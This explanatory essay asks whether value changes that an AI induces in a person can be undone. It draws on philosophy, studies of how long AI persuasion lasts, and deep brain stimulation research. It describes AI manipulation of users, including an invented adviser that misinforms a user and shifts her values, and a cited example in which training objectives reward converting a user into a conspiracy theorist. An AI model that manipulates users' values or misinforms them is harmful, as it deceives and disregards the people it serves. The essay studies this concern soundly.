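# Can value changes that an AI induces in a person be reversed?

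## What it would mean to undo a change in someone's values

An AI system that talks with people, advises them or selects what they see can change what they care about. An induced value change is a change in a person's values that would not have happened without this influence. An undo guarantee is a promise to reverse such a change if the person, or someone acting for them, asks. Whether anyone could truthfully make that promise depends first on what counts as reversing the change, and then on facts about persuasion, memory and the brain.

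In an invented case, Ruth is a 41-year-old physiotherapist who lives in her home town, near her mother and sister. She signs up for an AI adviser to sort out her savings, and within a few weeks she is talking with it most evenings, first about money, then also about work and how she spends her time. Eight months later, she cares much more about independence and professional standing and much less about being available to her family. She has taken a job at a hospital three hours away, sold her share of a house she owned with her sister, and stopped going to Sunday lunch. The adviser's advice was mostly sound, but it wrongly told her that hospitals in her home region had frozen physiotherapists' pay for five years. When her sister complains, the company that provides the adviser replies that Ruth has nothing to worry about, because it can undo the change if she ever wants her old priorities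 back.

### Values, preferences and traits

A value is a lasting disposition to treat something as important. It guides many of a person's choices, and the person would usually cite it as a reason for them. Ruth valued closeness to her family, which explained the house, the Sundays and the two jobs she once turned down. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) place values at the most abstract of four layers of motivation, above momentary wants, practical goals and commitments of identity.

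A preference is narrower than a value. It ranks one option over another, as when Ruth prefers the city post to the one at home, and it may express a value or only a passing want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "thin" concept because a ranking alone doesn't show why someone prefers one option; people construct the ranking from their reasons and values. Ruth might prefer the city because she values independence, or because the old house was damp. A company that got her to prefer home again would not necessarily have restored the value that used to keep her there.

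Values also differ from personality traits. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) use kindness as an example in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*. Someone with the trait tends to act kindly, while for someone with the value, being kind is an important motive. Ruth may be as warm as ever on the phone while her family counts for less in her decisions. An acquaintance who judged by her manner would miss the change and couldn't tell whether it had later been reversed.

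Values are fairly stable in adults, but the review *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* describes them as "not immutable" and able to shift in response to a deliberate intervention. Lake and colleagues had 2,875 Australian adults pick the most and least important value from each of 21 sets of five, then repeat the exercise two years later. The values people ranked higher tended to be more stable, whereas the strength of a trait made little difference to its stability. If Ruth's attachment to her family was among her strongest values, it should have been hard to shift. But once independence has become her top value, the same pattern gives little reason to expect it to fade by itself. The finding is weak evidence about a value that an AI has only recently made more important to someone, though, because the respondents were leading ordinary lives and were fifty-four on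 average.

### Why a false belief is easier to put right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case or regarding it as true. Ruth believes that hospitals near home froze pay. To undo that belief, the company has to show her the pay tables. The correction has a definite target because the facts determine whether the belief is true. A desire has no such target. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, the world can satisfy a desire or leave it unsatisfied but cannot make it false, so no table will show that Ruth is mistaken to care about independence. A definition of undoing that change has to refer to Ruth's own values, either those she held just before the influence began (the past baseline) or those she would hold now if it had never happened (the counterfactual baseline).

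Some philosophers reject the contrast, holding that some or all preferences are a kind of belief and open to the same criticism. Their opponents answer that we expect beliefs to fit the world, whereas desires are directed at making the world fit them, and that treating desires as beliefs conflicts with standard decision theory. The dispute probably matters less to a guarantee that value changes can be undone than to ethics, because even if there is a truth about what matters, Ruth's old values may have missed it too, and correcting her towards it would then differ from restoring those values.

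Some preferences depend on beliefs, and these are the easy ones to reverse. A person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities may well drop the preference if she stops thinking so. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey formalized this kind of change, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A fixed function *u* scores every complete way the world might be. The utility *U*(*X*) of an option *X* is the average of those scores over the worlds in which *X* is true, with more weight on the worlds the person thinks more probable. When she comes to accept a proposition *A*, her utility for *X* becomes *U*(*A* and *X*), the average over only the worlds in which both *A* and *X* are true. Because the scores don't change, restoring her old probabilities restores her old ranking exactly. To the extent that Ruth preferred the city because of the pay freeze,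 showing her the pay tables would fully reverse the preference, but it wouldn't get her old job back.

In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that much of what looks like changing taste, including addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing, comes down to changes in information, prices and income. If that were true of Ruth, her values never changed and better information would bring her back. But models that explain such changes through beliefs work only under strong constraints, which is a reason to doubt that they cover every case. The company could start by showing her the tables. If she says she would have gone anyway, her belief about the pay freeze was not why she went. Another false belief might be the reason, but that explanation gets harder to maintain if the company corrects one after another and she still doesn't return.

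A change in someone's basic evaluations is difficult to reverse even in theory. In the encyclopedia's example, a shopper who ranked mustard A first, B second and C third grows tired of A and starts to prefer C to it. The instruction "put C above A" doesn't specify where B should now go. Reversing a change raises the same problem. Suppose Ruth once preferred a job at home to one in the next town, and that one to a job in the city, but now puts the city first. Three rankings would satisfy the instruction to make her prefer home to the city again, since the job in the next town could come first, second or last. With only three jobs, a record of her old ranking would show which one to restore. But a value affects hundreds of choices, most of which Ruth had never considered, and she may have had no old ranking of those to record.

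### Temporary changes and controllable reversal

Even if the company knew which values to restore, its promise would still be ambiguous. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, separates two senses of "reversible" that matter in arguments over deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes to deliver adjustable electrical pulses to a chosen part of the brain. A change is reversible *simpliciter*, in Pugh's phrase, if it is temporary, meaning that a return to the earlier state is possible. "Full-blooded" reversibility, or controllable reversal, also requires that someone be able to control, at least to some extent, when and whether the earlier state returns.

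A common cold is temporary, but nobody can make it end on demand. In a short companion piece, *Reversibility, Colds, and Neurosurgery*, Pugh imagines a friend who tells someone in bed with a cold that its effects are "entirely reversible". The sufferer could reasonably ask the friend to reverse them now, and would learn that there is little to do except wait.

The company may be offering Ruth's sister the same sort of comfort. Perhaps its staff have noticed that many users drift back towards their earlier priorities within a year of closing their accounts. But the company guarantees that it can undo the change on request, and drift doesn't happen on request. To support that guarantee, it would need evidence that something it does brings people back sooner or more fully than leaving them alone.

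A single effect is either permanent or not. Pugh argues that the reversibility of a whole intervention comes in degrees, depending on how many of its effects are reversible and how much those effects matter. Minor surgery leaves a permanent scar and an amputation permanently removes a limb, but losing a limb matters far more. Eight months of advice also has many effects. Ruth can easily delete the budgeting spreadsheet, but she may never be able to mend the quarrel with her sister. If the company told her that ten of twelve effects were reversible, she would learn very little without knowing what the other two were.

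Once a patient has had a procedure, it will always be true that she had it. Pugh sets this kind of permanence aside as trivial, because the useful question about a treatment is which of its effects can still change. That seems right for most medical purposes. But Pugh also grants that such facts can affect which states remain open to a patient, and they plausibly matter more when the change is to a person's values. If Ruth puts her family first again, she will do so as someone who left them for a time, and they will all know it. Even if someone could erase her memory of the episode, her sister would still remember it.

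### Four things an undo could target

"Undo the change" also leaves open which change is meant. Someone trying to undo it could target the influence itself, which in Ruth's case is the evening conversations. They could target what she learned from those conversations, such as the arguments she remembers, new associations, and the habit of counting an afternoon with her mother as lost. They could also target the dispositions that this learning supports, including the changed value, or the choices she has made because of those dispositions.

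Ruth can easily stop the AI from influencing her further by closing her account. But she will still remember its arguments, and an afternoon at her mother's will still feel like lost time.

Removing the learning would go deeper, but even a procedure that erased everything Ruth took from those conversations might leave her regard for independence intact. She has since lived alone for a season, held down a harder job, and found that she likes both. The conversations started the disposition, but her own experience now helps sustain it.

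Suppose someone could restore the disposition directly, so that Ruth woke one morning caring about her family just as she used to. She would still be in a flat three hours away, under contract to the hospital, with the house sold and her sister not answering the phone. Arguably she would be worse off than the day before, because she would now mind these things.

Reversing only the choices also fails, because it restores Ruth's circumstances but not her values. The company might buy back her share of the house and persuade her old clinic to rehire her, but she would still want the city. She would return reluctantly and probably leave again.

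These targets also affect one another. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes preference and behaviour as a feedback loop, in which preferences shape what people do, but behaviour often comes first and creates new preferences. If this is right, whatever the company leaves in place could bring back what it removed. If Ruth regained her old values but stayed at the city hospital, she might come to prize the work again, even without the adviser.

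### Influence that nobody intends

Preventing such changes would be simpler than reversing them, but Kanwal and Tran call prevention "an implausible goal", even for a company that isn't trying to change anybody. People form many of their preferences while being asked, shown and offered things. For instance, more people favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are identical. An adviser has to put some option first and word its questions somehow, so no design is neutral. Asking Ruth every evening what *she* wanted out of the next ten years influenced her, even if the designers meant it as a courtesy.

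Training can unintentionally give an AI system an incentive to change a person's values. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) count a system as influencing a person when the person's evaluations develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. They work out which training objectives reward such influence. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The first exposure scores −100 by Bob's original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further exposure scores +100 by his new preferences. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations, each made with the preferences he has at the time, will therefore convert him whenever it plans over three or more steps (−100 + 100 + 100 = 100), even though its objective doesn't mention changing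 him. The numbers are made up and Bob has only two states of mind, so the example shows that the incentive can arise, but not how often it does.

Training the system on the person's initial preferences does not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues show that this can lock people into whatever they wanted when the developers measured their preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the worry to whole societies, where assistants that hold users to their past preferences could keep them attached to values that are going out of date. An adviser that kept steering Ruth back to Sunday lunch would also have been influencing her.

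The company also cannot count on users to notice and object. In *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, Buijsman and colleagues reply to a critic by pointing to emerging evidence that interactions with AI can change people's values without their noticing. Ruth may be unable to name the week her family began to matter less to her. If any useful adviser has this kind of influence, a way to reverse it seems a necessary safeguard, and how much it would have to reverse depends on how much of the influence lasts once the conversations stop.

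## How much of an AI's influence remains after the conversation ends

Some of an AI's influence on a person probably wears off on its own after the conversation ends. To estimate how much, researchers question people before a conversation with an AI, straight afterwards, and again weeks or months later. Retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains at the later date. Suppose a conversation raises people's support for a policy by 10 points out of 100, compared with people who chatted about something else. If the gap is 4 points a month later, retention is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%.

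The comparison group is needed because opinions change even without persuasion. On average, it shows what the persuaded people would have thought if no one had tried to persuade them, which is their counterfactual baseline. A study without a comparison group can only compare people's answers with their own earlier ones, which are their past baseline, and this can give a different result.

### Political opinions after one month and after ten

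The largest experiments are about politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk with a large language model that argued for one side of a political issue. The conversations averaged nine minutes. In the first of three experiments, the researchers followed up with participants a month later. GPT-4o's effect was measured against a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and 36% of the immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another.

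Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 people exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that roughly a third of this, or about one point at most, remained a month later.

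Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, waited much longer to follow up. They set AI systems against human persuaders, including championship debaters and professional canvassers, in text conversations about ten UK policies. People in the comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. In September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations (the median was ten), 2,782 people rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

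They put retention at 14% for the AI and 5% for the humans, but neither figure is precise. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and dividing those limits by 12.9 gives retention of 3% to 26%. The researchers hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, although they analysed it with the statistical models they had registered for the original experiments.

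The one-month and ten-month results don't fit a steady rate of fading. If people kept 40% of the remaining effect each month, an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point after ten months (12.9 × 0.4¹⁰), yet 1.9 points were left. The experiments used different models and issues, so this is a rough comparison, but it suggests that the effect fades quickly at first and then much more slowly. A company that assumed its users would keep drifting back at the first month's pace would therefore overestimate how fully they return to their earlier opinions.

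The effect on donations seems to have faded further. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had just talked with a persuasive AI gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group. Four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and could no longer detect an effect of the earlier conversation.

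### Moral judgements after two weeks

Moral views are closer than policy opinions to what worries Ruth's sister. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as a prohibition on harming someone, and the other argued that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more.

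In ten of the dilemmas a harmful act produces the better outcome, so someone who goes by rules rejects it and someone who goes by outcomes accepts it. In the other ten the harm brings less benefit, and both would reject it. By comparing a person's answers to the two kinds of dilemma, the researchers calculated separate scores for rule-based and outcome-based thinking. The averages were:

| Score | Chatbot people talked with | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
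|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based thinking | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based thinking | Outcome-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based thinking | Outcome-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Outcome-based thinking | Rule-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |

The rule-based chatbot raised its users' rule-based score by 0.83, and two weeks later they were still 0.60 above where they had started, so they retained 72% of the change (0.60 ÷ 0.83). By the same calculation, users of the outcome-based chatbot retained 81% (0.68 ÷ 0.84).

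This experiment had no group that went without a chatbot, so nobody knows how the scores would have changed without one. The only available substitute is the group that talked with the other chatbot. For the rule-based chatbot, that comparison group's rule-based score first fell by 0.05 and then ended 0.10 above its starting point. Subtracting those changes leaves an immediate effect of 0.88 and a later effect of 0.50, which lowers retention from 72% to 57%. The same adjustment barely changes retention for the outcome-based chatbot, from 81% to 83%.

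The substitute isn't neutral either. Lyu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 274 Americans, some of whom judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. People who talked with the rule-based chatbot scored higher than this group on rule-based thinking and lower on outcome-based thinking, so each chatbot may affect the score that the other was meant to change. But this experiment had no follow-up. Based on the first experiment, a good part of the shift probably lasted two weeks, but the exact share is uncertain.

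*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study that seems at first to show moral persuasion growing with time. In it, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the behaviour again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot tried to change the rating without saying so. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated everything again.

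The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Ratings that started above 5 fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation, and to 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings that started below 5 rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, among the 26 people who gave any and came back. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening, but the further change after the conversation was not statistically significant in either direction.

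Drift in the comparison ratings accounts for the apparent growth in leniency. Those ratings also fell slightly, by 0.03 points right after the harmless chats and by 0.20 after two weeks. Subtracting that drift leaves a chatbot effect of 0.47 points both times.

Even this is probably too generous, because of regression to the mean. Someone who rates a behaviour 8 out of 9 is partly expressing a stable view and partly judging more harshly than usual that day, so their next rating will tend to be lower whatever happens in between. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway. To check for this, the researchers looked separately at comparison ratings that began above 5. These held steady straight after the harmless chat but fell significantly over the next two weeks, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same.

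Teng and colleagues take this to show that the persuasion lasted, but it arguably shows that some of it disappeared. If the untouched ratings fell towards the persuaded ones, the gap between them shrank, and that gap is the chatbot's effect. The participants were still far from their past baseline, but their counterfactual baseline had moved closer to them. Regression to the mean is less of a worry for the ratings taken minutes after the conversation, when only the persuaded ones had moved.

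The same paper suggests that AI persuasion may outlast ordinary social influence, because an earlier experiment found that people stop conforming to others' opinions within about three days. The direct comparison between AI and human persuaders only weakly supports this. Both lost most of their effect, though the AI may have kept a somewhat larger share.

### When a study is too small to detect fading

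Two other 2026 experiments also followed people for two weeks. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) tried to increase intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong. They randomly assigned 400 Americans to either a structured 12-minute conversation about it with GPT-4.1 or an equally long chat about health care, pets or firefighters. On a seven-point questionnaire, the first group gained 0.19 points more than the second. Among the people who answered again two weeks later, the difference was still 0.19.

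The two estimates suggest complete retention, and the researchers report no detectable decay, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them extends about 0.09 points either way. People could therefore have lost nearly half the effect, or it could have grown by half. It is also unclear what they retained. The chatbot taught them that humble people are open to opposing views and revise their beliefs, and the questionnaire then asked whether they did the same, so some may have learned only which answer sounds better.

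The uncertainty is greater still in Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*. In the experiment with a follow-up, 554 people in the UK either had one of several conversations about refugees or chatted with a neutral bot, and 521 answered again two weeks later. The most effective conversation, a roleplay in which participants imagined leaving home or arriving at a border as a refugee, raised their willingness to support refugees by 7.7 points out of 100 compared with the neutral chat. After two weeks the difference was 5.9 points, or 77% of the original effect, but it was no longer statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 12.1 points, so the data are consistent with anything from the effect disappearing to it growing by more than half.

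The estimated effect on endorsement of refugee policies rose from 7.6 points to 9.6, which would be a retention of 126%, but neither figure met the researchers' standard for significance. To keep earlier answers from influencing later ones, they didn't question people before the conversation, which made real effects harder to detect. Bashardoust and colleagues estimate that properly testing the policy result would take about 200 people per group, roughly twice as many as they had.

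The seven studies suggest that part of the effect of one short conversation usually lasts for two weeks. In the political studies, which have large samples, more than half of the effect is gone after a month and most of it after ten months. Nobody yet knows whether changes in moral views really last longer than changes in political ones, because none of these experiments measured moral views after more than two weeks.

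### Why fading is not an undo

People had mostly drifted back after ten months, and the company could quote that result to Ruth's sister as good news. But the researchers only waited and then sent out another survey, so the change was temporary in Pugh's sense, not a controllable reversal.

To test the company's guarantee, researchers would have to persuade a group of people, try to reverse the change in a random half of them, and compare how far each half returns to its original values. They could try to reverse it through a second conversation with opposing arguments, but that would be a new influence, and its effect might also fade.

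We also can't infer much about any one person from an average. An average remaining effect of 1.9 points could mean that everybody kept 1.9 points, or that 85 people in every 100 returned completely while 15 kept the full 12.9, since 15 × 12.9 ÷ 100 is about 1.9. The company makes its promise to Ruth, and she might be one of those 15. Even an average of zero could include ten people who stayed changed, if ten others had moved equally far the other way.

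People respond very differently to the same conversation. Mahjabin and Baten counted someone as reliably changed only if their humility score moved by more than 0.78 points, which is more than measurement error would normally produce. Immediately after the conversation, 14.5% of the people who had discussed humility had reliably improved, compared with 4.5% of those who had chatted about other things. The average gain was only 0.19 points, so this minority had moved at least four times as far as the average.

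In the comparison group, 4.5% of people improved although nobody had tried to change them. If the same proportion of the persuaded group would have improved anyway, then the conversation didn't cause nearly a third of the improvements in that group. The scores don't show which ones, so it is hard to identify the people whose values need to be changed back. A comparison group can show how many people would have improved without the conversation, but not whether Ruth would have.

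### From a rating to a value

Teng and colleagues write about changes in "core moral values", but they measured how bad people thought eight particular acts were. If someone had come to care less about fairness at work, that should affect more than their rating of one unfair manager.

The evidence that the changes spread in this way is mixed. Teng's participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. Overall, the chatbot shifted these ratings slightly at first, but the shift was gone two weeks later. But when the chatbot had argued for strictness, people wanted significantly more punishment only at the follow-up. In the refugee study, people became more willing to help refugees but did not see them any differently. That could reflect a changed priority or a passing response to a moving story.

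The best sign that a chatbot's influence can extend beyond the topic discussed comes from the second experiment by Lyu and colleagues. After discussing the dilemmas, participants gave their views on 11 public policies that the chatbots hadn't been set up to discuss, including abortion, organ donation and compulsory vaccination. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's rule-based thinking, and people who thought that way were less willing to vote for all 11 policies. The researchers estimate that this route lowered support on abortion by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The outcome-based chatbot had no consistent effect on policy views. Participants gave these answers in the same session, and although the researchers showed in a different group that a shift could last, they never tested whether a shift that had spread to other issues also lasted.

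Memory is another problem, because in both moral studies people judged the same cases at the follow-up that they had discussed with the chatbot. Someone who remembered deciding that the manager wasn't so bad could repeat that verdict to be consistent, without having changed what she cares about. Testing people on new cases would have better shown whether their values had changed.

Changes in values may also fade differently from changes in opinions. People hold many policy opinions lightly, and those that a stranger can change in fifteen minutes may be especially likely to change back. Values are probably harder to change, and Lake and colleagues found that the highest-ranked ones tend to last. Ruth has already lost a house and a job because of her new priority, which is better evidence of a changed value than any rating.

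### What a single conversation cannot show about months of use

Most of these experiments tested a conversation of between five and fifteen minutes. Ruth talked with her adviser most evenings for eight months, perhaps 200 times. Influence that fades after one conversation can still build up over many. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each evening moves her by 1 point and that 5% of the accumulated shift fades before the next. The total then climbs towards

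1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20 points,

and stays near there for as long as she keeps talking. If she stopped, and the fading continued at the same rate, half of it would be gone in two weeks.

The sum assumes that the hundredth conversation has the same effect as the first and that this effect fades just as fast. Both assumptions may be wrong. People may get used to an adviser's arguments, so that each conversation adds less. Or they may rehearse the arguments, act on them and come to think of the conclusions as their own, so that later shifts fade more slowly or not at all. A short experiment can't tell these possibilities apart, because its participants go straight back to lives where everything that supported their old views is still in place, whereas Ruth's ordinary life had changed after eight months.

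Hackenburg and colleagues call for tests of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects they measured, and Bashardoust and colleagues ask whether repetition could keep a shift from fading. Longer experiments are possible. Teng and colleagues cite a randomized trial of extended chatbot use by Fang and colleagues (2025), but it measured psychosocial effects such as loneliness and dependence, not changes in values. To learn how much of Ruth's change would fade, researchers would need to follow people through months of ordinary use, have some of them stop on a randomly chosen date, and keep measuring what they care about long afterwards. Patients who have lived with deep brain stimulation for months or years offer a partial substitute, because a doctor can switch it off on a chosen day.

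## What remains when brain stimulation is switched off

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is probably the closest real case to an influence on a person that someone can switch off. A surgeon implants electrodes in the brain and connects them to a pulse generator under the skin of the chest. A clinician sets and can later adjust the strength, length and frequency of the pulses, and patients can turn the device on and off themselves. Doctors use DBS mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease and dystonia (involuntary muscle contractions that twist the body into abnormal postures). They are also trying it for severe depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and anorexia.

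Some effects of brain stimulation stop when the current is switched off, but others don't. If switching it off returned patients to how they were before, the company behind Ruth's adviser would have at least one precedent for its promise.

### What stops with the current

The main effects of deep brain stimulation depend on the current, whether it silences the neurons around the electrode, roughly as destroying them would, or disrupts abnormal rhythms across whole circuits. Researchers long held the first view, and *Deep Brain Stimulation* (Sremic, Krsek and Baticic, 2025) describes the second, newer one. Symptoms often change soon after a clinician changes the settings, though the effects can take up to a few hours to wear off (Meier and D’Sa, 2025, *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*). Dystonia can respond more slowly. According to the review *Evidence of Neuroplastic Changes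 after Transcranial Magnetic, Electric, and Deep Brain Stimulation*, its jerky movements improve quickly once stimulation starts, but its fixed postures improve only over weeks or months.

Stimulation can also affect mood and behaviour. The usual target in Parkinson's disease is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure in which the regions that control movement lie next to regions involved in emotion and thinking, so current meant for one can spread to the others. Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019) report in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* that clinicians then adjust the settings, turn the stimulator off or move the electrode, and the side effects disappear. They quote a patient who had stopped feeling like the same person on a day when the stimulation went up: "I knew what it was, so I knew it was fixable." The patient contrasted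 this with drugs, "which creep up on you". Eight months of evening conversations with an AI would surely also change a person gradually, making the cause harder to recognise.

### A patient who chose between two states

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes the best-known case, a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after he began stimulation, it had put him in a manic state that a mood stabiliser did not relieve. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood settled and his judgement came back, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. They found no setting that controlled these symptoms without making him manic. Leentjens, Horstkötter and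 de Wert (2017) explain that the range of such settings had narrowed as the disease progressed.

The patient could live in a nursing home with stimulation off, clear-headed but severely disabled, or on a psychiatric ward with it on, manic but able to move about and manage daily tasks. His doctors considered him competent with stimulation off, and in that state he chose the ward. They followed his wishes and had him legally committed to a psychiatric hospital.

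The changes in his mood and judgement, at least, could be reversed in a controlled way. Pugh values this control because it lets a patient experience each state before choosing one. A patient can't go back and compare after a surgeon has destroyed brain tissue.

But turning down the current did not restore the man's life of three years earlier. His disease had advanced, so without stimulation he was closer to his counterfactual baseline, the condition he would have reached untreated, than to his past baseline. He also still had his debts. And the state without stimulation wasn't a neutral one in which to decide, because a man who can't get out of bed may be unusually willing to accept mania if it lets him move.

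### Effects that outlast the current

The strongest evidence that the effects of brain stimulation can last after it stops comes from patients with dystonia. In *Shaping reversibility?*, Ruge, Cif and colleagues (2011) studied ten patients with the same genetic form of the disorder who had received stimulation for at least four and a half years. The researchers assessed them with the device on and again after two days with it off. On average, neither their symptoms nor brain measurements changed, which suggested to the researchers that years of stimulation had reorganized the motor system.

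Patients varied widely around the average. Those whose motor systems showed the most plasticity, or capacity to change, while the device was on kept the most benefit once it was off. Their devices had also used the least current. So after the same treatment for the same number of years, one person's old symptoms might return when the device was switched off, while another's might not.

Two days is a short test, and symptoms could still have returned in the third week. *Long-Term Clinical Outcome of Internal Globus Pallidus Deep Brain Stimulation for Dystonia* describes five patients who stayed better for much longer after their stimulation ended, with a median follow-up of 18 months. They had typically had their implants for more than six years. In four cases, doctors ended the stimulation because the patient had been doing well for a long time. They first pretended to switch it off, to check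 whether the patient's expectations were producing the benefit. Improvement can therefore last without stimulation, but we can't estimate how often from these cases, because doctors chose most of the patients for doing well.

The benefits of stimulation may persist longer after switch-off in patients who have been treated for longer. Pugh contrasts Ruge's patients with those in an earlier on/off study, which found no similar persistence after only six months of treatment. A case report, *Longterm Improvement After Cessation of Chronic Deep Brain Stimulation in Acquired Dystonia*, notes that symptoms may return rapidly when stimulation stops within the first few years. But a larger study, *Benefits of pallidal stimulation in dystonia are linked to cerebellar volume*, interrupted stimulation for two hours in 22 patients and found that those treated for longer did not worsen any less. Dystonia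 scores worsened by 18% on average. Nine of the 22 had hardly benefited from the treatment, which may have made a link harder to detect, but the evidence that benefits persist more after longer treatment still comes from small groups of patients in separate studies.

All of this evidence concerns movement. It shows that a brain can adapt to years of stimulation and keep working differently after the stimulation stops, but it is much weaker evidence about changes in character, and weaker still about changes in what a person cares about.

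The surgery itself can also have lasting effects. Pugh cites post-mortem studies that found a small amount of damage and scarring from inserting the electrodes, and perhaps also from years of stimulation. In another report he cites, two people developed epilepsy after DBS for chronic pain. Other effects of insertion wear off. Symptoms can improve as soon as the electrodes are in, before the current is turned on, and then get worse again. Torres Díaz, Ayerbe Gracia and colleagues (2025), in *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, argue that this early improvement distorted trials of DBS for depression. Although the improvement is temporary, it can't be controlled, because the device has no setting for it.

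Of all the after-effects, the "burden of normality" seems closest to what happened to Ruth. This is the difficulty some people have adjusting when a treatment works and a long illness no longer dominates their lives. Pugh, drawing on work by the philosopher Frederic Gilbert, writes that it can deeply affect patients' emotional lives, values and relationships. A man whose wife has dressed him every morning for ten years may find, once he can do up his own buttons, that neither of them knows what the marriage is now for. Switching off the stimulator would bring back his tremor but wouldn't restore the marriage as it was, because they would both still know what he was like without the tremor and what happened between them when it went.

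### Whether stimulation changes character at all

*Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, by Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, describes the claim that DBS changes personality as an "unchallenged narrative" with little evidence behind it. The amount philosophers have written about DBS and the self can make such changes seem common. Gilbert and colleagues searched more than 1,535 articles. According to Kubu and colleagues, 64 of the papers reported first-hand research, 21 of these identified changes in personality or related aspects of the self, and only eight (12.5% of the 64) provided significant evidence of them.

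None of those eight studies had a control group. Gilbert and his co-authors therefore suggest that the current may not have changed anyone directly. Patients may have struggled to fit back into their families and jobs once they were well, or the treatment may have exposed psychiatric problems that their other symptoms had hidden. They call for controlled studies to find out.

Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agree that such changes are relatively rare, but doubt that better trials could settle what causes them. If a woman's personality changes although her tremor is no better, and the change disappears when doctors turn off the current, the current is probably the direct cause. More often, though, the tremor improves and the personality changes together, and both effects disappear when the current is turned off.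 The stimulation may have changed her personality directly, or relief from the illness may have, and turning off the current can't show which because it removes both. To separate them, researchers would need patients whose illness had improved just as much by some other means. Few such patients exist, because doctors generally use deep brain stimulation as a last resort.

Pugh and colleagues think the cause of a change matters much less than whether patients have changed and whether that is bad for them. They may be right about the ethics, but anyone who promises to reverse a change needs to know its cause. If the current acts directly on a patient's personality, a doctor may be able to find a setting that treats her tremor without changing her personality. If she changed because she got better, the doctor could only try to reverse the change by making her ill again, and even that may not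 work, because she will remember being well.

Most of the research concerns personality traits. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, found very little evidence that traits change after DBS. Most studies found no change or gave mixed results, but most were too small to detect anything except a large effect, and only one was a randomized trial. Researchers have studied goals and values far less. Patients fairly consistently reported that they were better able to work, see people and enjoy their leisure. But someone who can get to her grandson's football matches again doesn't necessarily care about them more than she did before.

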